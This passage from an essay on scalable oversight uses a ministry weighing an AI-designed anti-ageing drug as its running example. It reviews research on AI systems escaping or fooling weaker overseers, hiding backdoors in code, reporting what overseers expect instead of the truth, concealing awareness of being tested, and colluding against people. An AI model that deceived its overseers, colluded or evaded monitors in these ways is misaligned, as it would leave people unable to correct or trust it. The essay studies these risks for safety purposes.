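Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how success changes as the gap between overseer and system grows. Their overseers were AI models, which they called Guards, and the models trying to get past them were Houdinis. They used the Elo rating system from chess. If a Guard has a rating of *G* and a Houdini has a rating of *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is

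1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Equal players each win half the time. A Guard that is 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

Each model also had a general rating, based on people's votes on which of two models gave the better answer. The researchers wanted to know how well this rating predicted skill in a particular game. They expected skill to stay flat while a model was too weak to play, rise with general ability, then level off once the model played perfectly. They found this pattern in a simple counting game, in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total and the one who reaches 21 wins. Whoever starts can always win by saying 1 and later reaching 6, 11 and 16, so greater general ability gave no advantage to a model that had already found this method.

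This possibility is encouraging for human oversight. If people could turn a check into a game whose best strategy they knew, even a superintelligence could not beat them. But none of the four more realistic games was as simple as counting to 21.

In Mafia, a party game, five villagers had to work out which player was secretly eliminating the others. In Debate, the Guard judged between two Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, a Houdini hid a malicious function in a program and the Guard looked for it. In Wargames, an AI system at an imaginary company tried to escape and the Guard tried to stop it, while another model decided what happened.

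The games differed in how much extra ability helped each side. In the debate game, stronger debaters were no better at fooling the judge, but stronger judges were harder to fool. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attackers more than the Guards, but only because stronger models more often wrote a hidden function that worked. When weaker models wrote one that worked, it was about as hard to detect.

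Engels and colleagues also considered a chain of oversight, similar to the one in Leike's talk, where people use a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. Adding steps makes each gap smaller and each step more likely to succeed, but every step has to succeed for the chain to work. Using the best number of steps for each game, the researchers calculated the chance of success when the final model was 400 points above the first overseer. The chance was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames, and it was lower for larger gaps.

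These numbers are far from what people demand of other dangerous technologies. Engels and colleagues point out that US rules require aircraft to have fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours of flight, and nuclear reactors to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year.

We probably can't learn much about the compound from the exact percentages, because the hidden functions were often obvious to people, and a model that escapes in a game may not be able to escape in reality. Debate might also do worse if the two debaters worked together to deceive the judge, which the experiment did not allow for. The differences between the games are more useful. They suggest the ministry should look for forms of checking where a cleverer adversary gains little, and the experiments give some reason to think debate is one.

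### The vault

If the ministry had an honest AI adviser, it could just ask whether the compound causes tumours. But people may find it hard to train a system to answer honestly when they do not know the answer themselves. In 2021 Paul Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center called this problem eliciting latent knowledge, and illustrated it with an imaginary vault.

An AI system operates the doors, locks and traps of a vault that contains a diamond. The system is good at predicting what the vault's cameras will show after any sequence of actions. The owners use its predictions to choose actions after which the diamond will still seem to be there. A thief gets in, takes the diamond and sticks a photograph of it in front of the camera, so the owners still see a diamond on the screen. The system can predict that picture only because, somewhere in its calculations, it has kept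 track of what the thief did.

The owners want the system to tell them whether the diamond is there, so they train it on thousands of cases in which they know the answer, rewarding it whenever it answers correctly. It could succeed in at least two ways. It could answer from its own information about the diamond, or it could predict what a person watching the cameras would believe and give that answer. Both methods give the same answers whenever the owners are right, so training on those cases rewards them equally. The answers differ only when the camera footage is misleading and the owners believe it, and then the owners don't know which answer to reward.

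Mistakes in the training examples can make things worse. Suppose the cameras fooled the owners in 1% of the examples. A system that reports the information it has would score 99%, because its answers would differ from theirs in those examples. Training would favour a system that predicts the owners' beliefs, which would score 100%.

The owners could install more cameras, weigh the pedestal or send somebody in to touch the diamond. These checks would make them harder to fool, and would be enough for an ordinary vault. But a more capable system could find sequences of actions that leave every check looking normal. People's own observations would then no longer help, so they would need the information the system has.

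The ministry would be in the same position as the owners if it trained an adviser on old drugs. Pharmacologists would reward the adviser for saying that a drug causes tumours when the records show that it does. The adviser might learn to report the truth, or it might learn to predict what pharmacologists would conclude from a trial. If the compound causes tumours that no trial would reveal, an adviser that had learned to predict their conclusions would call it safe. It could do this without meaning any harm, because training had taught it to agree with the pharmacologists.

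### Reading a model's internal activity

The owners of the vault might do better to look inside the system for what it knows about the diamond. A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers, which mean nothing to a human reader. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic uses to turn these numbers into text. One copy of the model converts a list of numbers into a written description, and another copy tries to recover the original numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the recovered numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to contain much of the same information.

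Nobody has to tell the system which descriptions are true, so training doesn't reward descriptions for matching what people believe. This avoids part of the difficulty with the vault. When Anthropic's researchers checked Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model believed somebody was testing it but did not say so, and the researchers confirmed these findings with other methods. In another test, AI agents that could use the descriptions were better at investigating a model that researchers had trained to misbehave.

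However, training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being accurate or easy to understand either. A description only has to contain enough for the second copy to recover the numbers. In principle, the two copies could use a phrase to stand for something other than what a person would take it to mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, but they tested this on matters they could check, such as whether a user's occupation was clear from the conversation.

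Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, spent years trying to break neural networks down into parts and explain how the parts produce behaviour. In December 2026 Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* announced that the team had shifted its attention to work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. The team had found it difficult to account fully for a model's mechanisms. It was having more success turning internal activity into text, and Anthropic already used tools of this kind to monitor its models, but the team did not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

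One reason for the shift is that people can now learn less from what models write down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report by the UK AI Security Institute, concluded that many of the properties that help people catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

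Reading internal activity would help the ministry most if the system knew that the compound was harmful and concealed it. A description that mentioned tumours would be a reason to stop while pharmacologists investigated, even if the tool was often wrong, but one that didn't mention them would be only weak evidence of safety. If the system had made an honest mistake, a perfect reading of what it believed would contain the same mistake. And if the compound acts through a process that biologists have never identified, there may be no words for it, and the system would have to teach them the idea before they could understand the description.

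### Many systems that nobody trusts

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Eric Drexler argues that people don't have to find one trustworthy system. He compares a well-designed group of AI systems to a large organisation, whose managers don't have to trust every employee. Some systems would compete to propose plans, and others would compete to criticise them. People would choose a plan, with advice from systems that compete to find problems in it. Specialised agents would carry out the plan in small steps, and other systems would monitor them and report to people.

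The systems might conspire against the people using them, but Drexler argues that people can make this very difficult. Conspiracies are easier to keep up when the members are few and alike, can talk freely and deal with each other repeatedly, and when the plot can survive a few defectors. People can choose the opposite of each condition. They can use many critics with different training and conflicting goals, limit what each can send to the others, and give them fixed memories so that none can return a favour. They can also set up the checking so that a single critic can ruin the plot by reporting a flaw.

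This is a good answer to part of the fifth premise. The ministry would not need to trust any one critic as long as it believed that they were not all hiding the same harm, and it could take steps to make it unlikely that they all were. Drexler wrote that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish the idea around 1990, so it is much older than the systems it now applies to.

But systems can agree on something false without conspiring. Suppose each of ten critics has a 50% chance of detecting a given harm. If their chances are independent, all ten will miss it in only one case in 1,024. Now suppose that none of them can detect one harm in ten, perhaps because they were all trained on the same biology papers. The ten critics will then miss about 10% of harms, and so will a thousand critics. Drexler's methods prevent critics from coordinating, but they don't supply facts that all the critics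 lack. Using systems with different training helps only to the extent that the training covers different facts.

Some evidence suggests that current AI systems are poor judges of work like their own. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), and graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the standard in the November results. Epoch also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. A study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability did not reduce this preference and could make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

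A critic built from the same model as the compound's designer might therefore approve the design because the critic would have made a similar one. The ministry can avoid this mistake by using critics from rival companies, or by hiding which system proposed which compound. A preference shared by all the critics would be harder to deal with, for instance if they all found elaborate explanations more convincing than simple ones.

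*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, argues that a system's criticism of its own results is no substitute for an independent check. It cites the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry system, who found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work. The most trustworthy discoveries in the survey came from systems whose results had to pass a test other than an AI model's opinion, such as a proof-checking program or a laboratory measurement. People often lack what they need to check a system's results. Of the 24 systems the survey examined in detail, 83% had published their code, but only 38% had published the records or settings needed to repeat a run.

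The ministry could demand those records and require critics to support their warnings with experiments whenever possible. Experiments would stop ten critics from persuading one another of something false about heart cells, because the results would show whether the cells stop beating. For tumours in year thirty, the critics would have to say which early signs doctors should look for in volunteers. If the critics all had the same wrong idea of how such tumours begin, the doctors would look for the wrong signs and find nothing.

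## Trusting experts when almost nobody can check

Most people offered the compound would never see what the critics wrote. They would ask a doctor, who would look up what the ministry had decided. The fourth premise of the pessimistic argument is that laypeople rely on experts, who in this case cannot check the compound either. But someone who cannot judge a drug may still be able to judge the people who recommend it. So whether the premise holds depends partly on what evidence patients and ministers have about experts, and on whether the same kinds of evidence work when the expert is an AI system.

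### Believing on someone else's reasons

Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never read a study of it. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argues that their belief can still be rational. If an expert, A, has good reasons to believe a claim, and a layperson, B, has good reasons to think that A has them, then B has good reasons to believe the claim too. B's reasons are about A, such as the years A has spent on the necessary research. They add nothing to the case for the claim itself, which still rests on A's evidence.

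B might instead trust C, who trusts A. But Hardwig insists that a sound chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence, because nobody can find out whether smoking causes cancer by studying what people believe about it.

Hardwig also thinks that people who refuse to depend on experts usually end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. A patient can object to a diagnosis, but only someone with the doctor's training can tell whether the objection is good. The patient may have to accept that it is bad even though it still seems convincing.

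Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data, then measured 300,000 events to find 47 of the kind they wanted. One author told Hardwig that many of the others would not know how a given number in such a paper was obtained. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it or fully understanding it, or only the community as a whole knows it.

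For most of what the ministry wants to know about the compound, the chain of trust ends with a person who has the evidence, such as whoever examined the volunteers' livers or counted the deaths. But no human has evidence about what the compound does in year thirty. If such evidence exists, only the AI system that designed the compound has it. Hardwig's formula doesn't require A to be human, so the chain could end with the system. The pharmacologists would then be laypeople too, and would need good reasons to believe that the system has good reasons.

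They would also lose a protection that experts normally provide. Hardwig points out that a biased or dishonest expert does less damage among colleagues, who can test the expert's arguments, than among laypeople, who can only accept or reject them. If the system gave the ministry a bad argument about year thirty, the system would have no human colleagues to catch it.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

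Hardwig describes a layperson's trust in experts as blind. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks it need not be. He lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use when two experts disagree, such as when one pharmacologist tells the ministry to license the compound and another tells it to refuse. The novice can consider the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who assess expertise, signs of self-interest or bias, and each expert's past success.

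A minister who listens to two experts argue will not know whether most of their premises are true, but can notice if one has an answer to every objection and the other has none. Goldman counts this as some evidence that the first expert knows more, but warns that a practised debater can be quick and smooth without knowing more. The warning matters much more with an AI system, because a language model can answer almost any objection in seconds and in fluent prose, whether or not it is right. The minister therefore learns little from seeing that it always has an answer.

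Degrees and licences record other experts' appraisals of the holder. A degree in pharmacology is good evidence that its holder can run a trial, because the examiners could do that themselves, but poor evidence that the holder understands a process in the body that none of the examiners had heard of. Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI systems, have the same limitation. Whoever writes a test must know the answers or have a way to recognise them, so a high score does not directly show how well a system does on questions that nobody can mark.

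Financial bias is often the easiest to find. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of reports with non-profit sponsors and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The ministry can look up who paid each pharmacologist and whether the AI system's developer will profit from the compound, but not whether the system has aims of its own. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because a novice then hears the same mistake from everyone. The compound would create such a bias, since every pharmacologist who reviewed it would be growing older and might badly want it to work.

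Goldman thinks past success may be the best evidence of expertise. Few people could say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether there is one. If someone keeps making predictions that only an expert could make, and laypeople see them come true, the laypeople can infer that this person knows something they don't. Luck is an unlikely explanation when each question has many possible answers.

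By predicting thousands of laboratory results, an AI system could build a better record in a month than a pharmacologist does in a career. But it would have no record of predicting what the compound does after thirty years. The ministry could partly make up for this if a hospital still had blood samples from the 1990s and records of the donors' later health. The system could predict from the samples alone which donors had developed cancer, and doctors could check its answers the same day. Success would be good evidence that the system understands how cancers develop over decades, provided it had never seen the records. But none of the donors took the compound, and a system trying to mislead the ministry would have good reason to answer these questions correctly.

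Some philosophers doubt that novices can do much with evidence like this. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up on Goldman's question. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* doubts the experts themselves, citing studies in which their judgements under uncertainty were not significantly more accurate than novices' and showed much the same biases. This is a weak objection to trusting a chemist's report on the purity of a sample, which involves little uncertainty, but a stronger one to trusting a pharmacologist's opinion on whether an unfamiliar drug will be safe for decades.

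### Three approvals from one report

The ministry will probably ask several experts and feel more confident if they all approve. How much more confident it should be depends on why they agree.

Suppose that before consulting anyone the ministry gives the compound a 10% chance of being beneficial, which is the same as odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that each expert is four times as likely to approve a good compound as a bad one. By Bayes' rule, the ministry should multiply its odds by a number *L* for each approval:

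new odds = old odds × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × *L*₃

If the experts judge independently, each *L* is 4. The odds become 64 to 9, and the chance that the compound is beneficial rises to about 88%.

Now suppose that all three experts read the same AI-written report, could not follow the compound's biology, and approved because the report was favourable. The first approval still multiplies the odds by 4, because a good compound was four times as likely as a bad one to get a favourable report. But after hearing from the first expert, the ministry can predict that the other two will approve whether the compound is good or bad, so their approvals leave the odds unchanged. The final odds are 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%, and a hundred more experts who relied on the report would not raise it.

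Goldman gives the general condition. If *X* has already approved, the number for a second expert, *Y*, is

*L*₂ = P(*Y* approves | *X* approves, compound good) / P(*Y* approves | *X* approves, compound bad)

This can equal 1 even if *Y* doesn't always follow *X*. If *Y* goes along with *X* 80% of the time, and equally often for good and bad compounds, *Y*'s approval adds no evidence beyond *X*'s.

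Most real cases fall between these extremes. If the second and third experts had read the report but also looked for mistakes in it, each of their approvals might multiply the odds by 1.5. The chance would then be 50%.

John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people could assume experts' opinions are independent unless there is evidence to the contrary. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field have very often learned from the same few authorities. The objection is stronger when experts also consult the same AI system, since two pharmacologists who have never met may have asked it the same question.

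To address this, the ministry could give one expert the raw trial data but not the report, and ask another to write down what would count against the compound before reading anything. Goldman allows that someone who reads an expert's reasons can also add evidence, by thinking of objections the expert missed and finding that they fail.

Independence helps little, though, if each expert can barely tell good compounds from bad ones. Suppose three pharmacologists work separately but can look only for known kinds of damage, which the system has designed its compounds to avoid. Each might then be only 1.1 times as likely to approve a good compound as a bad one. Three independent approvals would raise the chance that a compound is good from 10% to about 13%. The figure of 88% assumed that the experts did not copy one another and that each could tell good compounds from bad ones fairly well. The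 second assumption conflicts with the fourth premise.

### The client and the expert

John Wentworth thinks people in the ministry's position may not even find a real expert. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that this is impossible, but the client hears only that it might be difficult.

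Wentworth considers the sketch too optimistic because it includes a real expert. A client who knows that little is at least as likely to hire someone equally ignorant, or someone who understands the problem and is happy to hide it, as a real expert. Paul Graham, a programmer and investor, similarly argues that people without taste cannot recognise a good designer from a portfolio, and that design prizes often go to whoever is fashionable.

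In Wentworth's example about AI, somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan. The model does not try to answer truthfully. It only predicts what text would usually follow such a question on the internet. A colleague with tools for reading the model's internal activity confirms that it is not planning to deceive anyone, and their boss concludes that they can trust the answer. They have checked for dishonesty without noticing that the model never considered the question. (Wentworth guesses that this particular mistake would be obvious to at least 30% of the people who want to outsource alignment research to AI, and expects real mistakes to be subtler.)

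The clients in these examples don't know that anything has gone wrong, so they have no reason to try again. Wentworth therefore advises anyone who hopes to hand alignment research to AI to learn as much about alignment as they can first. Even partial knowledge makes them more likely to notice a bad answer.

People routinely pay others for work they could not do themselves, and it usually goes well. They can do this when success is easy to see. President Kennedy could not have designed a rocket, but he could have offered a prize for landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home, because nobody would have needed engineering knowledge to decide who had won. An 18th-century king who offered an equally large prize for a smallpox cure would have had trouble awarding it, because doctors had no standard way to tell whether a medicine worked.

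Wentworth accepts that such arrangements sometimes succeed, but he thinks this is usually because the buyer could have done the work, or because the product is so standard that other experts would notice if it were bad. Placebos easily fool patients, for instance, but doctors have some idea of what other doctors' treatments should do. Wentworth's uncle, who runs a septic-tank business, wanted something less standard, a simple program to track his customers. He could tell that the one he got was slow and full of faults, but he could not tell in advance which programmer was competent, and he could not afford to keep paying for whole programs until he found a good programmer.

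A reviewer of Wentworth's essay also replies that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. If this were mostly false, someone who solved alignment could not convince other researchers any better than someone who was wrong, and open debate would be useless in every field. An AI system could also learn to explain its answers in whatever way helped its audience most. But the reviewer warns that people who do not understand the subject cannot easily test whether the explanations remain honest on the questions that matter, and that a careless company might ask its AI for advice and get a careless plan. The reviewer thinks outsourcing could still be somewhat useful to people who moved one step at a time and had strong safeguards against deception, which nobody yet knows how to build.

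These replies help the ministry with some parts of its decision. It could offer a prize for a drug that halted ageing, because a trial would show whether death rates stopped rising with age. But a prize for a drug with no late harms would not work, because the ministry would not know when to pay it. Explanations also help only with ideas that people can learn in the time they have, and the ministry turned to experts because it had no such explanation.

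### The strongest expert community

Mathematicians can fail to finish checking a proof, even though they are perhaps better than any other group at finding out whether a colleague is right. They do not have to wait for outcomes, as doctors wait to see whether patients recover, and a proof is supposed to contain everything a reader needs to check it.

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of Kepler's 1611 conjecture that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the one grocers use to stack oranges. The proof, on which Samuel Ferguson also worked, consisted of about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of computer programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, asked 12 referees to check it. After several years they reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, but could not certify all of it and had run out of energy. The journal published the proof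 in 2005, and Hales and colleagues settled the matter in 2014 with a formal proof.

Every idea in Hales's proof was human, and the referees were among the best people in the world to check it, but it was too long for them to finish. They did very well to tell the editors exactly how far they had got. The ministry would be lucky to have experts like them, since a pharmacologist under pressure to approve the compound might report being 99% certain and leave out what remained unchecked.

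AI systems have since begun to solve problems faster than mathematicians can absorb the solutions. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected in a letter on 11 September 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that the letter came a week after AI solved one of the field's biggest open problems, and that many other mathematicians share the medallists' alarm.

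According to Cornelißen (2026) in *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*, the medallists deny that solving problems is the purpose of mathematics and call it "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They do not deny that AI can solve important problems. In the past, anyone who solved a famous problem had usually found a new method on the way, so a solution was a good sign that mathematicians understood more than before. Solutions may stop being a good sign of understanding if companies train AI systems to produce them as fast as possible.

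The Chinese journalist 刘 (2026) explains the medallists' reasons more fully in *陶哲轩、邓煜等25位菲尔兹奖得主联合发警告！*. Mathematicians normally present a new result to each other, argue about it and simplify it until students can learn it. Some ideas take decades or centuries to come into wide use. Companies have announced some AI solutions too hastily for anyone to extract the new ideas or credit earlier work. Teachers set problems mainly to develop the abilities that research requires, and the medallists also worry that students who can get the answers from a machine may never develop them.

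Goldman would ask what interest the medallists have. They built their careers on solving hard problems, so they stand to lose status if machines do it better. They wrote the letter within a week, and Terence Tao, who signed it, acknowledged that they had not had time to consult more widely. Still, few people can better judge whether mathematicians understand the new results.

Their complaint bears on what experts will be able to do later. It doesn't cast doubt on the results, because a computer can check a formal proof even if people learn little from it. But somebody has to read a theorem's definitions and decide whether they capture what mathematicians meant. If nobody learns to do that well, computers will still accept proofs, but people will be less sure what has been proved. Similarly, pharmacologists who spent twenty years approving drugs because an AI system recommended them might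 be worse at judging the next drug than those who approved the first.

Experts in AI research could recently still tell when an AI system's work was not good enough. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions that other researchers had answered but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. They could judge the results because they had spent a long time on the same problems, whereas a client who only wanted an answer might have accepted both.

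### Keeping the work within human reach

If experts can no longer judge what AI systems produce, people can hold the systems back until the experts catch up, or they can let AI systems do the judging instead. Most proposals for holding systems back come from AI companies' research, where the problem already arises in practice.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield report in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) that AI writes at least 75% of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They expect the volume of code to overwhelm human reviewers long before any single piece is too hard for them to understand. In a large sample of public AI projects, they found that reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code in mid-2026 than in early 2024. The rate fell to 36% of its earlier level for changes that showed signs of AI use, and to 46% for the rest.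 This suggests that reviewers are paying less attention, though it does not measure how much they understand.

Their remedy is an examination. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models, and study it without warning the team responsible. The auditors then call the team at short notice to a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes. The team has to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display documents, but not to answer questions. No single person has to know everything, as long as somebody in the room understands each important part. If the team fails, the company may not release anything that depends on the work until it has fixed the gap in understanding, and repeated failures bring heavier penalties.

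A company would not have to audit everything. If a share *f* of its projects would fail, the chance that *n* randomly chosen audits include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a quarter of the projects would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, auditors would need 90 audits for the same chance, so they would also need to look for warning signs. Bodkin and colleagues admit that no company has tried the idea. Auditors might go easy on a company that pays them, and companies might weaken the rules to keep up with competitors.

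Audits would help less with the ageing compound. The chemists could explain how they made it and the statisticians how they analysed the trial, but nobody could explain why it stops people ageing. Bodkin and colleagues do not require teams to explain the root causes of an AI model's behaviour, because nobody in the industry can. If the ministry made a similar exception for the compound, the compound could pass an audit without anyone knowing why it works; otherwise, it would fail every audit until somebody understood it.

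People could also approve the important decisions and leave the details to machines. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) proposes this for software. Humans would decide what each part of a program must do and which trade-offs to accept, and automatic checks would compare every change with those decisions. The decisions are few and short, so people can still read them when they can no longer read the code.

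Gholinejad uses a simple model to show why reading every change stops working. Agents make *r* changes a week, and each relies on *k* records of earlier decisions. Each record has a probability *s* of being out of date. Reviewers can read at most *c* changes a week, and they catch a fraction *d* of the affected changes they read. When *r* is at least *c*, the number of affected changes that get past them each week is

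[1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ] × (*r* − *cd*)

Suppose each change relies on five records, 5% of records are out of date, and reviewers can read 100 changes a week and catch 80% of those that rely on an out-of-date record. If agents make 100 changes a week, between four and five affected changes get through review. If they make 1,000, about 208 do. Ten times as many changes therefore lead to 46 times as many possible mistakes getting through, even though the agents are no more careless. These numbers are illustrative, and Gholinejad has not measured whether the proposed system helps.

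The ministry already works a little like this. It decides which risks are acceptable and leaves others to find a drug that meets its conditions. But an automatic check can only compare the compound with conditions that somebody thought to write down.

Slower AI development would give people more time to understand the designs they already have. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, outlined legislation under which a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help to build the next one, though he opposes a general pause. Ninety days might be enough to clear a backlog of unread code or hold a round of comprehension audits. But some mathematical ideas take decades to spread, which suggests that 90 days would be far too short to absorb a new branch of biology. A delay long enough for that would have to bind every country that could make the compound,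 and people would die waiting if the compound worked.

### Handing over the judging

Other researchers expect people to fall behind whatever they do, and ask how people could safely hand the judging over to AI systems. Joshua Clymer has described a step-by-step approach. Developers would first build an AI system that faithfully imitates an excellent human researcher doing three months of work. Copies of that system would together build and check one that does six months of work, which would build one that does a year's, and so on. Humans would need to be sure of the first system, and each system would then be responsible for judging a successor only a little more capable than itself.

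Getting from three months of work to a thousand years takes 12 doublings. If each handover had a 99% chance of preserving the system's good intentions, and nothing later repaired a failure, those intentions would have about an 89% chance of surviving all 12 handovers. At 90% per handover, the chance would be about 28%. Clymer thinks later systems could repair some failures, because a varied group of them could notice when one began to reason badly. Critics reply that the steps may not be possible at all. Some work has to happen in order, so several researchers with three months each cannot always do what one could do in six.

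Clymer meant this scheme mainly as an illustration. In practice, Clymer expects developers to train AI systems on many tasks with known answers, then add some training in which people judge the work with AI help. Joe Carlsmith, who has also written about automating alignment research, would begin with experimental work because people can evaluate its results more easily than those of conceptual work. Carlsmith also distinguishes judging a system's output from judging the process that produced it, so people who could not assess a conclusion might still have grounds to trust how the system reached it.

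Yudkowsky objects that the first judges may be wrong in a way they cannot see. He imagines the charitable funder Open Philanthropy in 2020, convinced that human-level AI would not arrive until around 2050 and wanting an AI that would tell it if this belief was groundless. It can train the AI only on its own staff's judgements. Whenever it holds an essay contest about its mistakes, the judges give the prize to somebody who argues that the danger is even smaller than they thought. An AI trained on those prizes would learn to write reassuring essays. Training can produce an AI that gives good answers if the judges can recognise them, but it cannot give the judges that ability.

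Breaking the handover into small steps does not solve this problem, because a flaw in the first judges could pass down the whole chain. Training on tasks with known answers might solve it. Whether a program runs or a prediction comes true does not depend on anyone's opinion, so a system could learn sound habits of reasoning from such tasks and apply them to questions its trainers get wrong. It is uncertain whether the system would do so honestly, because its trainers, like the owners of the vault, could not tell whether it was reporting the truth or what they expected to hear.

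If developers catch a system planning to betray them, it is not obvious what they should do next. Training it until the signs disappear may only teach it to hide them. One suggestion is to keep the detector out of training, discard any system it catches, and train a new one by a different method. Suppose the detector catches 90% of treacherous systems and never accuses an honest one. A system that passes then has about a 9% chance of being treacherous if half of all newly trained systems are, and about a 91% chance if 99% are. The suggestion therefore works only if developers already have methods that produce honest systems fairly often, which they may not know.

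If people handed over the judging, the ministry would eventually receive a verdict on the compound from a system that no pharmacologist could assess. It could ask whether each system in the chain had been right to trust the next, but it would be no more able to judge the later systems than the compound itself. People can best examine the first handover, when the system taking over is only slightly more capable than they are. This would require experts who still understood their own field well enough to examine that system, and comprehension audits might help preserve that expertise.

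## What counts as a beneficial outcome when people cannot follow it

Even if the ministry had a complete and accurate forecast of the ageing compound's effects, it would still have to decide whether those effects are good. People disagree about what makes someone better off, and some effects may be so unfamiliar that people have no opinion about them yet.

### If ants could direct humans

Nobody can give an example of an option that no human could imagine. Conitzer avoids this problem by asking what would happen if ants could make humans serve them, and describes the results in seven short imaginary memoirs by these humans. The humans succeed only if they do what the ants want in the ants' own terms, which may differ from what humans think is good for ants.

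The ants might begin by asking people for help with familiar tasks. People build bridges for the colony and kill anteaters with spears, but they never study anything else. When a disease starts killing the ants, nobody knows what to do.

The ants might instead give people a strong feeling of satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater near a colony. People then breed anteaters on farms that cover much of the land, release them next to colonies and spear them, sometimes after the anteaters have eaten many ants. The ants would think this worse than having no humans at all if they understood it, but they have no concept of a farm. Conitzer points out that in most stories about badly chosen goals, people could have foreseen the disaster, whereas the ants could not understand theirs even afterwards.

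Any rule strict enough to prevent the farms also prevents a cure for the ants' fungal disease. If people may study the world but must act as before, they can identify the fungus but can only go on building bridges. If they may only give information, they can tell the ants where to find food but cannot explain infection. If they may act on what they learn, but only in ways the ants recognise, they can lead infected ants away from the nest but cannot use an antifungal.

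The ants do better if they let people do anything except change what ants hold sacred, such as the anthill. People then build laboratories on Mars, spread through the galaxy and plan how to steer the Earth to safety as the Sun changes, all to protect the ants. But the ants have to stay on Earth in the same kind of hill forever, though they might have liked to live on other planets in slightly different hills.

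In the last memoir, people try to work out what the ants would want if they understood what people understand. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides that some ants would like to travel at near light speed, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. The engineer who works on the spaceships knows that the Council disagreed about this, and no ant can say who was right. Conitzer doubts that the question is meaningful, because an ant that could understand relativity would be a different kind of creature.

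Ants cannot understand how the antifungal or the spaceship works, but they would welcome the result of the antifungal, which is more living ants, while they have no view about the result of the spaceship. The ageing compound is like the antifungal because it prevents deaths that people already want to prevent, so a ministry that banned every design it could not understand might lose as much as the ants did. A society whose members live for centuries is more like the spaceship.

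### How far people resemble ants

In the thought experiment, Conitzer assumes that a superintelligence would exceed us roughly as much as we exceed ants, that people can make it do what they ask, and that nobody enhances human brains to keep up.

The gap might be much smaller. A superintelligence might understand every subject at a level that a very talented person could almost reach in one subject after a lifetime of study. People could then contribute usefully to decisions, with a lot of effort and help. Conitzer sees little reason to expect this, because humans appeared so recently that they are unlikely to be near the limit of intelligence. Conitzer also notes that people still have no good intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century, but this is weak evidence that we are like ants. Physicists can calculate with quantum theory and teach it to students, while no ant has even a rough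 idea of what a fungus is.

Unlike ants, people can also ask what a word means, write down the answer and come back the next day with an objection. If Deutsch is right that people can in principle understand anything, this difference is enormous. Even someone who rejects his view can accept that the ministry will understand most of a plain forecast about illness and death.

Conitzer finds it more realistic that the first dangerous systems will be vastly better than people at some things, such as engineering, and worse at others. The ants are a warning about an extreme case, but the ministry could be in the ants' position about one effect of the compound while understanding all the others.

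### A drug that changes its users' wants

Suppose the forecast is that adults who take the compound will stop ageing and stay healthy. Within about five years, they will also stop loving their own children more than other people's. They will remain kind and as happy as before, and ten years later nearly all of them will say they are glad they took it. Most parents who hear this forecast say the change would horrify them.

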